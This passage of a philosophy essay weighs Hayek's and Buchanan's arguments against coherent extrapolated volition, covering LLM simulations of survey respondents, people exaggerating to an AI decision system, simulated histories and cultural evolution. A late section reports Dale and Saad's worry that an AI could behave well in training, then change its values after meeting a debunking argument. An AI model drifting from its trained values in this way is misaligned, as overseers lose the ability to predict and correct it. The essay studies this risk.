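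The driving example weakens the argument more than Cosmos Institute allows. Machines learned to drive from examples of people driving, without anyone having to put the skill into words, and people act on their values all the time. The widow can't explain why the grave matters, but she visits it every Sunday and has written to the council twice. The point about what gets recorded is stronger, although it is partly an argument for recording more. People also learn from teachers and parents what is worth noticing, and they still come to notice other things.

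Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, also defended Hayek in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. He quotes Hayek's remark that the knowledge in question "cannot enter into statistics" and concludes that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with it. This seems too quick, because Hayek's complaint was that statistics lump different things together. A language model can read each person's own account without first reducing it to a total, so it avoids that particular fault.

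### How well models predict individuals

Experiments that use language models to imitate particular people provide some direct evidence. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built an agent for each of 1,052 Americans from a two-hour interview, then compared the agents' answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, with the people's own answers.

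The agents matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 per cent of her answers when asked again, an agent that scores 85 per cent on this measure gets 68 per cent of her answers right. Agents given only a person's demographic details scored about 70 per cent, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), so the interview added about 15 points. That is quite strong evidence that people convey a good deal of what they think by talking, without having to list their values.

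The results differ greatly from one question to another, as a sample from the study's figures for GPT-4o shows.

| Subject of the question | Agent gave the person's answer | Score relative to the person's own consistency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person has moved since age 16 | 75% | 85% | 0.72 |
| Prayer in public schools | 75% | 91% | 0.40 |
| Whether women are suited to politics | 78% | 88% | 0.28 |
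| Government spending on health | 70% | 91% | 0.36 |
| Special efforts to hire and promote women | 33% | 58% | 0.33 |
| Government spending on space exploration | 33% | 45% | 0.17 |

The agents do well on biographical facts, which an interview about someone's life is likely to cover. On 17 questions about whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things, they matched the person's answer 56 per cent of the time on average, which is about 75 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. On space exploration they matched 33 per cent of the time, the same as picking one of the three options at random.

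On the question about women in politics, the agents were right 78 per cent of the time, but the correlation was only 0.28. If most people give the same answer, an agent can score well by predicting that answer for everyone, and it will mostly be wrong about people who disagree with the majority. An AI that collected values this way would be least accurate about unusual values, which are also the hardest to guess.

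Respondents were also inconsistent. The figures for hiring women imply that they gave the same answer two weeks later only about 57 per cent of the time. No system can reliably predict an answer that the person herself doesn't give consistently, and it is unclear whether she has a settled attitude to collect.

Some later work predicts groups instead of individuals and uses no interviews. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a small model trained on survey results. The model was right 84.3 per cent of the time about the direction in which a group differed, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographic information. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, large general-purpose models that were shown a few examples, were right 82.9 and 80.9 per cent of the time.

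The small model's advantage looks smaller when measured by the share of people who would have to change their answers for the prediction to match the survey. On questions the small model had not seen, from families of surveys it had seen, its figure was 4.5 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for the statistical model and 5.6 per cent for a prediction that used the national figures. A good deal of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing what the country as a whole thinks. On entirely new questions, the small model did worse than both Claude models, with an error of 4.7 per cent against 3.7 and 3.3.

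These studies suggest that there is no sharp line between what people can articulate and what a machine can learn, but they leave much of the problem untested. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the interview study compared recorded answers, without following people over time or asking those who knew them well to judge the imitation. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) warns that the personal characteristics given to such agents may explain only a limited share of the differences in people's judgements. Earlier researchers also found that models prompted to play survey respondents distort the spread of opinion and exaggerate effects. The General Social Survey asks about spending on roads but not about what a man owes his brother's children, and an agent can pass the test without having learned anything the survey's designers didn't think to ask about. Cosmos Institute's point about who chooses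 the data therefore applies here.

So tacit knowledge is a weaker obstacle than Hayek's defenders suppose. It remains serious for values that leave little trace in what people say or do, and for minorities whom a model may treat as though they agreed with everyone else. More capable systems with more data will probably reduce both problems.

### Who would tell it the truth?

The people whom Park and colleagues interviewed had little reason to mislead anyone, because no public decision depended on their answers. People may have a reason to mislead an AI that will act on what they say. Suppose the AI will choose between the road and the cemetery by adding up how strongly people feel. A hundred commuters would each gain 1 from the road, and five families would each lose 15. The total gain is 100 and the total loss is 75, so the AI would build the road. If each family says that it would lose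 25, the loss comes to 125 and the cemetery stays. The commuters can respond by saying that they would each gain 2, and the AI ends up measuring how much each side is willing to exaggerate.

Something like this already happens on a small scale. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes how agencies that sell better positions in search results now also help clients appear in ChatGPT's answers. He expects people to exploit an AI system's criteria more as more of them are set centrally. He is writing about systems that advise people, but his point applies more strongly to a system that decides on everyone's behalf.

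Economists have devised rules that give people a reason to state their wishes honestly, for example by charging each person for the loss that her stated wishes impose on others. These rules work best when people are willing to weigh what they want against money, and are least suitable when they are not, as with a family that would refuse any sum for a grave.

A very capable AI might also detect the exaggeration. It could notice that the commuter often takes the longer route for pleasure, and discount his complaint. But people who know that the AI is watching their behaviour can change that too. The commuter might leave home at five every morning for a month. The AI would then need to know his reasons, and the surest way to learn them would be to read his brain completely, as Yudkowsky imagined for Fred.

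Reading people's minds would remove the obstacle if they agreed to it. Whether they would agree depends on what they expect the AI, or the people who control it, to do with the results. Acemoglu makes a related point about planning. Stalin had enough information, and he caused the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s by using it to take as much grain as he could, not by failing to compute the right allocation. Anyone who remembers such cases has a good reason to keep some things from a powerful collector, however intelligent or well-meaning it seems. If the collector reads people's minds without permission, it overrides something that nearly all of them value.

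Making an AI more intelligent therefore does much less to remove the obstacle of incentives than to remove the other two. The strength of this obstacle depends on how much the AI will decide and how far people trust it, and a more capable system will usually be given more to decide. The collection premise is probably false if it means that no mind could ever hold what people value, but it remains plausible if it means that people won't willingly reveal all of it to a system with power over them. Designers can reduce that reluctance, though, by building a system that people have reason to trust or by giving it less power to misuse what it learns.

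## Can values be foreseen before people form them?

Suppose everyone in the town with the cemetery trusts the council's AI enough to let it read their brains, and it reads them perfectly. It then knows what each resident cares about today, including what the widow can't explain. But the road will last for eighty years, and many of the people who will drive on it or miss the graves have not been born. Even a perfect reading of present minds would therefore not refute the foresight premise, which concerns values people have yet to form.

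### The mind and its own advance

Hayek (2011) wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty*, first published in 1960, that "the mind can never foresee its own advance". He thought the mind keeps changing as it adapts to its surroundings, and that people's aims change with it. In a free society, a few individuals take up a new aim, which most people may later share. For example, few Europeans climbed mountains for pleasure before the eighteenth century, but some people now arrange their lives around climbing.

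Hayek's case for freedom depends on this claim. He thought there would be little case for liberty if people could know all their future wants and everything that affects their present ones. In his view, freedom is useful because it lets many people try things, and some people come up with what others will want once they see it.

On one reading, the claim about the mind is almost a matter of logic, but it limits only what people can foresee about themselves. A woman who could state today the moral insight she will have next year would already have it. Her father, who had seen other children grow up, probably knew when she was eight that by sixteen she would care about things that bored her then. The AI in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is in something like the father's position, so it is not logically impossible for it to predict people who know less than it does.

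Hayek also thought that new ideas and aims come largely from accidents, when someone with a particular mix of habits and knowledge meets circumstances that suit them. An outside observer trying to predict those aims would therefore have to know the circumstances too. Suppose that in thirty years a flood drives the townspeople up to the cemetery, and they come to see it as the place that saved them. An AI that read every brain in town today would find no information about the flood.

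An AI that acts on its forecasts has a further difficulty, because its actions change what people go on to experience. Yudkowsky noticed in 2004 that CEV has to predict what people will value, but its own actions will be one of the main influences on those values. He was still looking for a way to keep the calculation from looping forever.

### What competition discovers

In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of his 1968 German lecture, Hayek (2002) argued that competition makes sense only where nobody knows the result beforehand. It would be absurd to hold a race or an examination if everyone already knew who would come first. He complained that economists studying competition had assumed that firms know which goods are scarce and how much people want them, knowledge that would make competing pointless. In his view, competition is how people find out which things are goods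 at all.

If ends arise in a similar way, then public arguments, religious movements and new ways of bringing up children are also contests whose results nobody knows in advance. But "discovery" can mean two different things. An exam reveals what the candidates already know, and a good teacher could often have worked out the marks without it. A race creates its result, because there is no winner until somebody crosses the line. If people discover values as an exam reveals knowledge, a clever enough AI might find them without waiting for anyone to argue, but if forming values is more like running a race, there are no values to find until people have formed them.

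The comparison with markets may also make the process look better than it is. In a 1982 issue of the journal *Literature of Liberty* (Online Library of Liberty), the economist Karen Vaughn pointed out that people soon drop a technical idea that doesn't work, whereas moral ideas have only "a very nebulous reality test". Even in markets, according to *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), the benefits of innovation are ambiguous because its consequences are inherently unpredictable. The foresight premise therefore supports only the claim that nobody can now list the values people will form, and gives no reason to expect those values to be good.

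### Buchanan's omniscient designer

The economist James Buchanan, who later won the Nobel Prize, gave the foresight premise its most ambitious defence in a short note, "Order Defined in the Process of Its Emergence", which appeared in the same issue and is available from the Online Library of Liberty. He was responding to Norman Barry, who had written that spontaneous orders look like the product of an omniscient mind. Buchanan thought that defenders of the market who say this concede too much, because they imply that a designer who knew what everybody wanted and what resources existed could impose the result the market would have reached. The market would then be only a good way of handling information, and an AI that had the information could do without it.

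Buchanan objected to the assumption that people bring a complete utility function to market. If they did, their trades would follow automatically from it, and nobody would really choose anything. He thought that people do make real choices and form their rankings by making them. Suppose a man goes to an auction to buy a chair and comes home with a viola. An economist can afterwards write down a function that ranks the viola above the chair, but in Buchanan's view no such ranking existed that morning, and the man did not know what he would choose until he was there. Buchanan concluded that it is "logically impossible" for even an omniscient designer to know in advance what people will choose, unless they have no free will.

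If this argument worked, it would defeat CEV however intelligent the AI was. But the man not knowing what he will choose does not show that nobody else knows. His wife may have watched him stop outside music shops for years.

The rest of the argument depends on free will, understood to mean that nothing before a free choice determines it. A determinist, who thinks that earlier events determine everything people do, can accept most of Buchanan's description and still reject his conclusion. If two chess programs use no random numbers, the game they will play does not exist until they play it, yet anyone with copies of both can run them on another computer and learn every move in advance. Similarly, the man may form his taste for the viola only at the auction, but an exact enough model of him and the auction would produce the same taste. The determinist can grant that a predictor may have to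 run the whole process to learn the outcome, since this does not show that nobody can learn it in advance.

Hayek could not have used Buchanan's argument, because he regarded free will as a "phantom problem". He thought that people's conduct results from their inheritance and experience, and that holding them responsible makes sense because it influences what they do. He also thought that other people can predict that conduct with certainty only in exceptional circumstances. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind* attributes to him the stronger claim that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind. If he did believe this, his reason must have been the mind's complexity, since he thought the will itself was caused.

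Mario Rizzo, another contributor to the 1982 issue, tried to rule out determinism directly. If causes rigidly determined social orders, he argued, time would add nothing, and the orders would have existed from the first day. But an event can be determined long before it happens, as the laws of motion already settle the date of an eclipse in 2090.

Buchanan's conclusion can still hold in a weaker form if it rests on chance instead of free will. Yudkowsky accepts that some physical events are random. If such events affect what people come to value, for example by changing the weather or whether two people meet, then even a being that knew everything about the present could predict only a range of values people might form. This version depends on how often small causes have large effects on people's values, which nobody has measured.

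### Patterns without particulars

People often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if an AI could not model them without creating simulations so detailed that the simulations were themselves people. In reply, he conceded a good deal to Hayek. He wrote that no amount of computing power could simulate people perfectly, and that nobody could perfectly extrapolate humanity "before running the process". He claimed only that an AI could predict abstract features of the result. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would have 78 to 82 per cent of people agreeing with some proposition, without knowing which people. He thought an AI could not predict that a particular person would walk into a barbershop in Spokane in five years. But he expected groups to be more predictable than individuals, and people's wishes to converge most where the need was most obvious.

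Hayek called this kind of prediction "pattern prediction". In the 1968 lecture, he said that the theory of the market can predict the type of order that will form but not particular events. An economist can predict that if a city holds rents far below what tenants would pay, more people will look for flats than find them, but not which family will go without. According to Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science*, Hayek thought that even economics, the most developed social science, could predict only general classes of events.

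Part of his reason was a shortage of data. In his Nobel lecture, Hayek said that in subjects such as economics the facts anyone can measure are necessarily limited. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* identifies a separate problem implied by his method, which is that the theory itself may be incomplete, so even all the data would not yield a full explanation. An AI that had read every brain would have solved much of the data problem, but it would still need a correct theory of how people change their minds about what matters, and nobody has one.

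So Hayek and Yudkowsky largely agree about what anyone can predict, but they would use a predicted pattern differently. Hayek wanted people to use it to choose general rules, then work out the particulars themselves. CEV acts directly on a pattern in people's future wishes. The difference hardly matters if the wish is to avoid starving. But the safest predictions about values concern needs that people already have, while the foresight premise is about new values, which are harder to predict. Someone in 1700 could have predicted that people three centuries later would still love their children, but probably not that many of them would give money to protect whales.

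### A thousand histories

Suppose an AI can model humanity growing up together for a century, and runs the model 1,000 times. Every run starts with the same people, but different chance events happen to them. At the end of 990 runs, nearly everyone wants to wipe out a disease that kills small children. At the end of 600 runs, nearly everyone accepts that parents may choose their children's personalities, and in the other 400 nearly everyone regards this as an outrage.

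Under CEV, the AI would act on the disease, because almost every history leads to the same answer and the people in those histories agree with one another. It would not settle the children's personalities by the majority of 600 histories to 400, because people's extrapolated wishes vary too much. It would keep the options open until people decide for themselves.

If instead 60 per cent of people accepted the practice in every one of the 1,000 histories, the AI could predict the outcome with confidence. The difficulty would then be a lasting disagreement between people, which CEV would have to settle by weighing the two sides.

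More computing power would not remove the spread. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a share p estimated from n runs is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For the children's personalities, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 0.015, so the true share of histories that accept the practice is probably between 57 and 63 per cent. With a million runs, the AI could estimate the share to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but it would still not know which way people would decide.

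Waiting also affects the outcome. If the AI lets parents choose in the meantime, the first generation of designed children may grow up content with the practice and settle the question. If it forbids them to choose, nobody finds out what the practice is like. Yudkowsky's rule that a "no" should need less agreement than a "yes" seems to favour forbidding it, at least where people could not undo the results. Hayek would have disliked that answer, because he thought a society stops experimenting once a single agency can prevent others from trying. He thought a civilisation that allowed only actions whose results it could predict might come to a standstill, because nothing would happen to teach it anything new.

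The ten histories that kept the disease may result from an error in the model or from a cruel sect taking power. But in one of them, somebody may have discovered that the disease protects its survivors against a worse one. Hayek held that a freedom used by one man in a million may matter more to society than a freedom that everybody uses, and a rare history might matter in the same way. The AI could allow for this by presenting the discovery to the people in the other 990 histories, as the condition that people "knew more" seems to require. CEV can therefore use a rare discovery if at least one run contains it, but if none does, the AI will have no sign that it has missed anything.

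### Copies who never agreed

The example assumes that the model is good. Suppose the AI instead uses a coarse model, which represents groups and percentages rather than individuals and treats moral opinions as spreading the way fashions do. Running it would take fairly little computing power, and nobody in it could suffer. But it would leave out the flood, the argument over dinner and the novelist who changes her readers' minds. If the foresight premise is right, new values come from events like these, so all 1,000 histories might agree only because they leave out the same things. Running a model many times shows how much chance affects its results, but not whether the model is right.

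Developers can test a model's prediction of what people will decide by waiting to see, but not if an AI has already acted on the prediction. Hayek saw a similar problem with competition. An observer can check how well it discovers facts only if he already knows them, and then the result is of little interest. Developers could also ask a model to predict the opinions of 2000 from what people knew in 1900, but they would have to make sure it had learned nothing from the twentieth century. Even then, success would show only that the model can predict changes like those that have already happened.

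An exact model would avoid these omissions by emulating every person in full. But an emulation that reasons and grieves just as its original does may well be conscious, though philosophers disagree about this. If it is, 1,000 histories would begin with about eight trillion people. They would live through wars and illnesses simulated only to produce a forecast, and those still alive when a run ended would cease to exist. None of them would have agreed to take part. Consent from the originals would not help much, because the copies would be the ones to suffer and die. Each exact history would also be only one of many that could have happened, so the AI would have to run more of them to measure the spread, and each would add another eight billion people.

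Yudkowsky recognised part of this problem. He thought a rule against conscious simulations might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals, bias its results, or stop the extrapolation from starting. The AI would need to know which simulations count as conscious before it could simulate anyone safely, but the rule might prevent it from extrapolating what people would decide about that. He postponed the question, telling readers to ask him again in a year.

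The choice between a coarse model and an exact one is easier for some questions than for others. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, because their differences average out. Some human wishes may be equally easy to predict, and a very rough model might be enough for emergency first aid.

Averaging over individuals fails where one person can change the outcome. Hayek thought that new ends start with a few individuals, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that a science fiction novel, or a bird chirping outside a programmer's window, might have a huge impact on humanity's destiny. A model too coarse to contain people may therefore be good enough for stopping a plague, but there is little reason to trust it about what humanity should become. The foresight premise is a serious objection to any version of CEV that tries to settle the long-term future, but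 it does not rule out using CEV for emergencies.

### Whether a predicted choice counts

Even a correct prediction may not have the authority of a choice. Suppose a man has a flawless forecast that his girlfriend would accept if he proposed, and he registers their marriage without asking her. He has wronged her even though the forecast is right. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious woman because she would have agreed has probably done nothing wrong, since nobody can ask her in time. A prediction can stand in for a choice that someone cannot make, but it has much less authority when they could choose for themselves.

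Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He wrote that a CEV has "no moral authority", and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. He expected people would have to answer moral questions by making decisions. He also thought CEV should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might stop thinking and consult it instead. If they did, an AI trying to work out what they would think might find only that they would ask the AI.

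This makes CEV's position rather awkward, because it would change everyone's life without claiming the right to persuade anyone. Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that humanity faces an emergency. That is a good reason to act against the disease, since children would die during a century of debate, but it does not justify imposing an answer about children's personalities, which people can take their time to decide.

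In his note, Buchanan distinguished judging a result by what it contains from judging it by the process that produced it. Suppose officials have a perfect opinion poll, cancel the election and install the candidate who would have won. The country gets the same government, but the losers now have a fair reason to reject it, though they would have accepted defeat in an election. People who decide something together often want to make the decision themselves, as well as to get it right.

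Making a choice also changes the people who make it. In the 1,000 histories, people reach their views through a century of arguments and mistakes. If the AI acts on their conclusions, living people get a rule without the experience that would have led them to accept it, and some may find it abhorrent. Their later selves would have approved, but that is weak evidence that the rule is good. Hayek pointed out that people's wishes change along the way, so it is doubtful whether calling the later state better has a clear meaning. Yudkowsky would reply that CEV counts only changes that people would want to undergo. Yet people in both the 600 histories and the 400 may have changed in ways that people today would endorse, and each group would be horrified by the other.

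## Do inherited values deserve deference?

The people in all 1,000 histories start with inherited values and use them to judge every change they make. The standpoint premise is Hayek's view that people can't proceed any other way. The deference premise adds that an AI that replaced long-lived rules wholesale would lose the knowledge they contain. Both premises draw on Hayek's theory of where rules come from, but the deference premise also requires inferring that a rule is worth keeping because it has lasted.

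### How rules outlast their reasons

Suppose merchants in one market town keep their promises to strangers because they fear a saint who punishes liars. Outside traders come to prefer the town, so it grows rich, feeds more children and attracts migrants. Neighbouring towns begin to copy its customs, including the fear of the saint. After a few centuries, merchants across the region deal honestly with strangers, although nobody worked out that honesty is good for trade.

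According to *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell, 2000), Hayek thought that groups adopted rules such as private property, contract and honest dealing for accidental reasons, and that the rules spread because the groups that had them gained people and wealth. In his account, people disliked many of these rules because they went against feelings that had suited small bands, such as solidarity within the group and suspicion of strangers. Nobody could justify the rules by argument either, so Hayek placed them between instinct and reason. He set out the theory in full in the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, so it doesn't depend on *The Fatal Conceit*, whose authorship is doubtful.

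Hayek also used the theory to explain the mind. He wrote that man "became intelligent by submitting to new rules of conduct", and Perote-Peña thinks recent anthropology supports him (*F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, 2025). Making even a bow or a hut takes a long sequence of steps that no individual could have worked out from scratch, so people had to become good at imitating others before they could invent well.

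People can still criticise what formed them. A pupil who learns arithmetic from a careless teacher can use it to find the teacher's mistakes, though she has to trust some of it while she corrects the rest. The standpoint premise is only that people must likewise rely on some inherited values while they criticise others. CEV can accept this, since it begins from people's present judgement. The deference premise is more ambitious, because it holds only if competition between groups has worked as a test of those values.

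### Do groups compete enough?

Biologists long doubted that selection between groups could achieve much, because selection inside each group tends to undo its effects. In a simple example, two towns of 100 people each contain some honest people and some cheats. Honesty helps everybody in a town but puts the honest person at a disadvantage. If a share h of a town is honest, each honest person there passes her conduct on to 0.8 + h people in the next generation, and each cheat passes his on to 1 + h.

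| Honest people in town A | Honest people in town B | Honest overall at the start | Honest overall a generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 52.9% |
| 55% | 45% | 50% | 46.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 46.4% |

In the top row, the honest share falls in both towns, to 78 per cent in A and 17 per cent in B. It still rises overall because A grows to 164 people and B only to 116. When the towns are similar, this advantage disappears and cheats gain overall. Even the gain in the top row would be temporary unless something kept the honest share high in A.

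Group selection probably had little effect on genes among early humans. Perote-Peña points out that victorious tribes absorbed the people they defeated, and that people avoided incest by marrying outsiders, so groups stayed genetically similar. Culture can keep groups distinct much better, because children and newcomers copy the majority, and people will punish a cheat even when it costs them money, as players did in experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Perote-Peña concludes that Hayek was ahead of his time in relying on cultural group selection when most biologists had abandoned the genetic kind.

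This is good evidence that the mechanism is possible, but it supports the deference premise less than it seems to. Once enough people are willing to punish, they can enforce almost any rule, including a pointless or cruel one. The conformity that lets group selection work therefore also lets bad rules last a long time.

It is also unclear how often one society has replaced another as Hayek's theory requires. *Evolution or Moral Realism?*, a review of *The Fatal Conceit*, observes that American society has changed greatly since the eighteenth century without a fitter society replacing it. It adds that Russia and China had very large populations, although Hayek argued that supporting many people requires a market order. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues that market morals themselves have maladaptive tendencies, so Hayek's test might not favour the rules he wanted to defend.

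### From lasting to being good

Even a perfect test would have shown only whether a rule helped groups to grow or spread. Hayek's critics accused him of forgetting this. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that evolution has no tendency to find the best outcome, and the sociologist Björn Hallerod argued that Hayek would have to accept even Nazism, since it existed. In *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, Whitman (1998) agrees with the critics about evolution but replies that they misread Hayek, who repeatedly denied sharing the belief of Voltaire's Pangloss that everything is for the best. Hayek wrote that he no more thought surviving traditions were necessarily good than he thought cockroaches had moral value. He also accepted that judges and legislators might have to revise whole sections of the common law.

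Whitman then asks whether the theory commits Hayek to the view anyway, and answers from biology. Selection finds the best design only with unlimited time and an unchanging environment. Otherwise, organisms keep features they no longer need, such as the human appendix, and lack features that would help them. One species of gannet lays a single egg although it could raise two chicks. Harmful traits also travel with useful ones, and belief in the market town's saint may have survived because it came with honest dealing. A false belief can even last without any such benefit to the group. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, ask why so many societies have kept divination, which doesn't seem to predict anything.

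In Whitman's account, an idea also has to pass two filters. People must find it attractive enough to adopt, and those who adopt it must survive. An idea can pass one filter but not the other. After industrialisation, the habit of having fewer children spread from one European woman to another, although those who adopted it left fewer descendants.

Some bad rules can't be improved gradually. If everyone drives on the left, no driver can usefully experiment with the right. Sweden successfully moved all its traffic from left to right on a single Sunday in 1967. Whitman concedes that evolution alone gives no general reason to prefer small reforms, since a much better arrangement may be very different from the present one. To defend that preference, Hayek has to add that reformers usually know too little to find the better arrangement. He thought this was true of socialist planners, but Swedish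 traffic engineers could see right-hand driving working in neighboring Norway.

Whitman's defence clears Hayek of the charge but also weakens the deference premise. If some inherited rules are useful, some useless and some harmful, somebody has to sort them, and Whitman gives this job to social scientists. They would need to know what each rule does, which the argument assumes its followers do not know. This leaves a presumption in favour of old rules, which is strongest where a bad rule would have ruined its followers quickly and weak where the harm fell on people who had no say.

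James Buchanan thought Hayek nonetheless counselled too much passivity. Buchanan had discussed early drafts of *The Fatal Conceit* with him in 1982. In his review of the book, *Hayek and the Forces of History*, Buchanan asks whether people must remain "quiescent" before cultural evolution, and does not share Hayek's apparent faith that it works out well. In Buchanan's view, Hayek rightly saw that nobody should plan the results of a market, but wrongly applied the same lesson to the laws that markets need. People can choose laws deliberately without choosing what will happen under them. The complaint fits the tone of *The Fatal Conceit* better than Hayek's career, since he had designed a constitution himself. But Buchanan is right that the theory gives Hayek no reason to prefer his constitution to whatever evolves without it.

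### When the testing stops

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point in his blog post *More Fatal Conceits*. Cultural evolution produced trade and property, but it also produced governments that hampered trade and, more recently, socialism. Trust in evolution therefore doesn't explain why Hayek counts socialism as a mistake. Hanson thinks Hayek was really relying on economic theory and on the observation that markets are associated with wealth and growth. He adds that Hayek seems to believe modern people are more vulnerable than their ancestors to flattering ideas about reason, but never explains why in *The Fatal Conceit*.

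Hanson fills the gap with what he calls cultural drift. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed him, quotes his argument at length. Cultural evolution needs many different cultures, enough pressure to weed out the bad ones, and a world that doesn't change too fast. Hanson thinks all three conditions have weakened. Nations absorbed hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and a worldwide elite culture is now absorbing the nations. Cultures rarely die because of peace and wealth. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years. The people societies most admire are also often activists who changed those societies' values for reasons unrelated to survival.

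He says this about norms that people can change only together, such as those about marriage and raising children, not about gadgets or business methods, which one firm can vary and customers can reject. The bottom row of the table shows the problem. When the towns are alike, nothing rewards a town for keeping a rule that slightly burdens each person and helps everyone. Whitman noted in 1998 that if the whole world counts as one community, its rules could drift a long way by chance.

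Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates, from which he predicts several centuries of shrinking population and little innovation, until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, take over. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* doubts this forecast. Charles Jones, whose model Hanson uses to link population to innovation, said he was not making a forecast, and machines might replace the missing inventors. But the argument against deference depends only on the more plausible claim that nobody has tested the values of the last century or two in the way Hayek described.

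*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a better objection by asking for whom drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection is working as it should. Hanson asks people to look at their culture from outside, yet he fears losing liberality and innovation, which he values as a member of that culture. The standpoint premise therefore seems to apply to him too. He could answer that insiders are allowed to worry about their culture's survival, but then survival is only one of the things they value, and they may be willing to give up some of it for the others.

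Changes in values over time are a problem for Hayek's argument, which defers to inherited rules because they have survived a long test. Values that changed recently have not passed that test, and older values passed it in preindustrial societies. A consistent follower of Hayek might prefer the morals of 1700, which had survived for a long time but permitted the slave trade.

If chance has also altered the standards by which CEV would correct people's wishes, giving people more facts need not restore them. Hanson thinks the kinds of rational analysis people have used over the last few centuries have been "quite inadequate" for changing morals without making them less adaptive. Having people grow up farther together might even make things worse if it reduced the remaining cultural variety.

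Yudkowsky can reasonably reply that CEV never took survival as its standard. People who would mind dying out could learn about drift and count it among their reasons, and people who truly wouldn't mind have made no mistake by their own standards. So the argument is more damaging to Hayek, whose case for deference depends on selection having worked. But the AI still can't tell whether a group learned its settled wish or drifted into it, if the group would endorse the wish either way.

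*Machine Culture* argues that AI systems already affect which cultural variants arise, how people pass them on and which ones last. Jan Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026) illustrates the danger in this with a case from southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. The belief died out with the communities it ruined. Kulveit argues that ideas could never be much more harmful than this to the people who held them, because they needed living people to spread them. An idea that spread mainly between AIs would not have this limit.

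One commenter replied that such an idea would more likely be indifferent to people than hostile to them. That is probably right, but an indifferent idea may also be bad for people. The argument gives Hayek's followers a reason not to extend their trust in old human traditions to customs that emerge among machines.

### What the origin of a value proves

Philosophers have drawn almost the opposite lesson from evolution. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives an example. If you learned that someone had given you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, your belief could still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill. It shaped people's values by favouring whatever helped them reproduce rather than whatever was true,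 so people have no good reason to trust those values.

Hayek and the debunkers agree that selection works without regard to moral truth, but they draw different conclusions because they ask different questions about rules. A ban on theft may carry a great deal of information about how to keep a large trading society going, and none about whether property is just. Hayek used a debunking argument himself. He thought people's longing for a society that shares everything came from life in small bands, and so was a poor guide for a society of millions.

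Some debunking arguments target one kind of value, such as selfishness, the desire for revenge or the preference for one's own species. Others target all moral values at once, and these threaten to make alignment impossible, because there would be no trustworthy values to align an AI with. Dale and Saad point out that choosing an indirect target doesn't help. Someone who tells an AI to follow the true moral theory has used her own values to choose that instruction, and the argument has already discredited them. This is the most destructive form of the standpoint premise. Most people will sensibly conclude that an argument with this result has gone wrong somewhere, and Dale and Saad also think that these global arguments are probably the least plausible.

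CEV seems safer because it is based on what people would want and doesn't require their wishes to match an independent truth. But people who knew more would know where their values came from, and some might then abandon them. Dale and Saad add that debunking could affect the procedure itself. If ideas of fairness evolved because they helped groups cooperate, that might bear on which way of combining wishes is fair. If suspicion of outsiders evolved for similar reasons, that might discredit a rule about whose wishes to leave out.

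It is hard to say where this kind of debunking should stop. Selection explains parents' special love for their own children at least as well as it explains distrust of foreigners, so an AI that learned to discard the distrust might go on to discard the love. Dale and Saad describe a similar AI that correctly rejects prejudice against animals, then also rejects people's special concern for friends and family. They see a risk in any AI that can follow such arguments, because it could behave well throughout training, then encounter a debunking argument and change its values.

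They conclude that designers should prefer an AI that changes its values too little in response to these arguments over one that changes them too much. Handling the arguments badly could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, though handling them correctly wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which can act only when nearly all of them agree and whose members people can replace. In a small test, three copies of GPT-4 might argue as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad is only a product of evolution, then ask them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget, with one vote against enough to block the proposal.

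The proposal is a kind of deference, but Dale and Saad justify it by the risk that a mistaken change may be irreversible, rather than by any wisdom in old values. This seems a better justification than Hayek's, because it holds even if the values have drifted. It assumes that waiting is safe, which they admit is false on a motorway or in a war.

### Slavery

Slavery is the hardest case for deference, because it passed every test Hayek's theory offers. It lasted for thousands of years in societies that had little contact with one another, and Athens and Rome grew powerful while practising it. Most economic historians now think it was still profitable in the American South in 1860. *Evolution or Moral Realism?* concludes that Hayek left out the most obvious account of why slavery is wrong, that its wrongness is a moral fact independent of habits and traditions. That may be so, but someone living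 among slave-owners would still have had to discover that fact with a mind shaped by her society.

People did use immanent criticism to condemn slavery, judging it by other rules that their listeners accepted. In 1772 the English judge Lord Mansfield freed James Somerset, whose owner was holding him on a ship to send him to Jamaica for sale, after finding that nothing in English law allowed it. Eighty years later Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked Americans how they could celebrate a declaration that all men are created equal while slavery continued.

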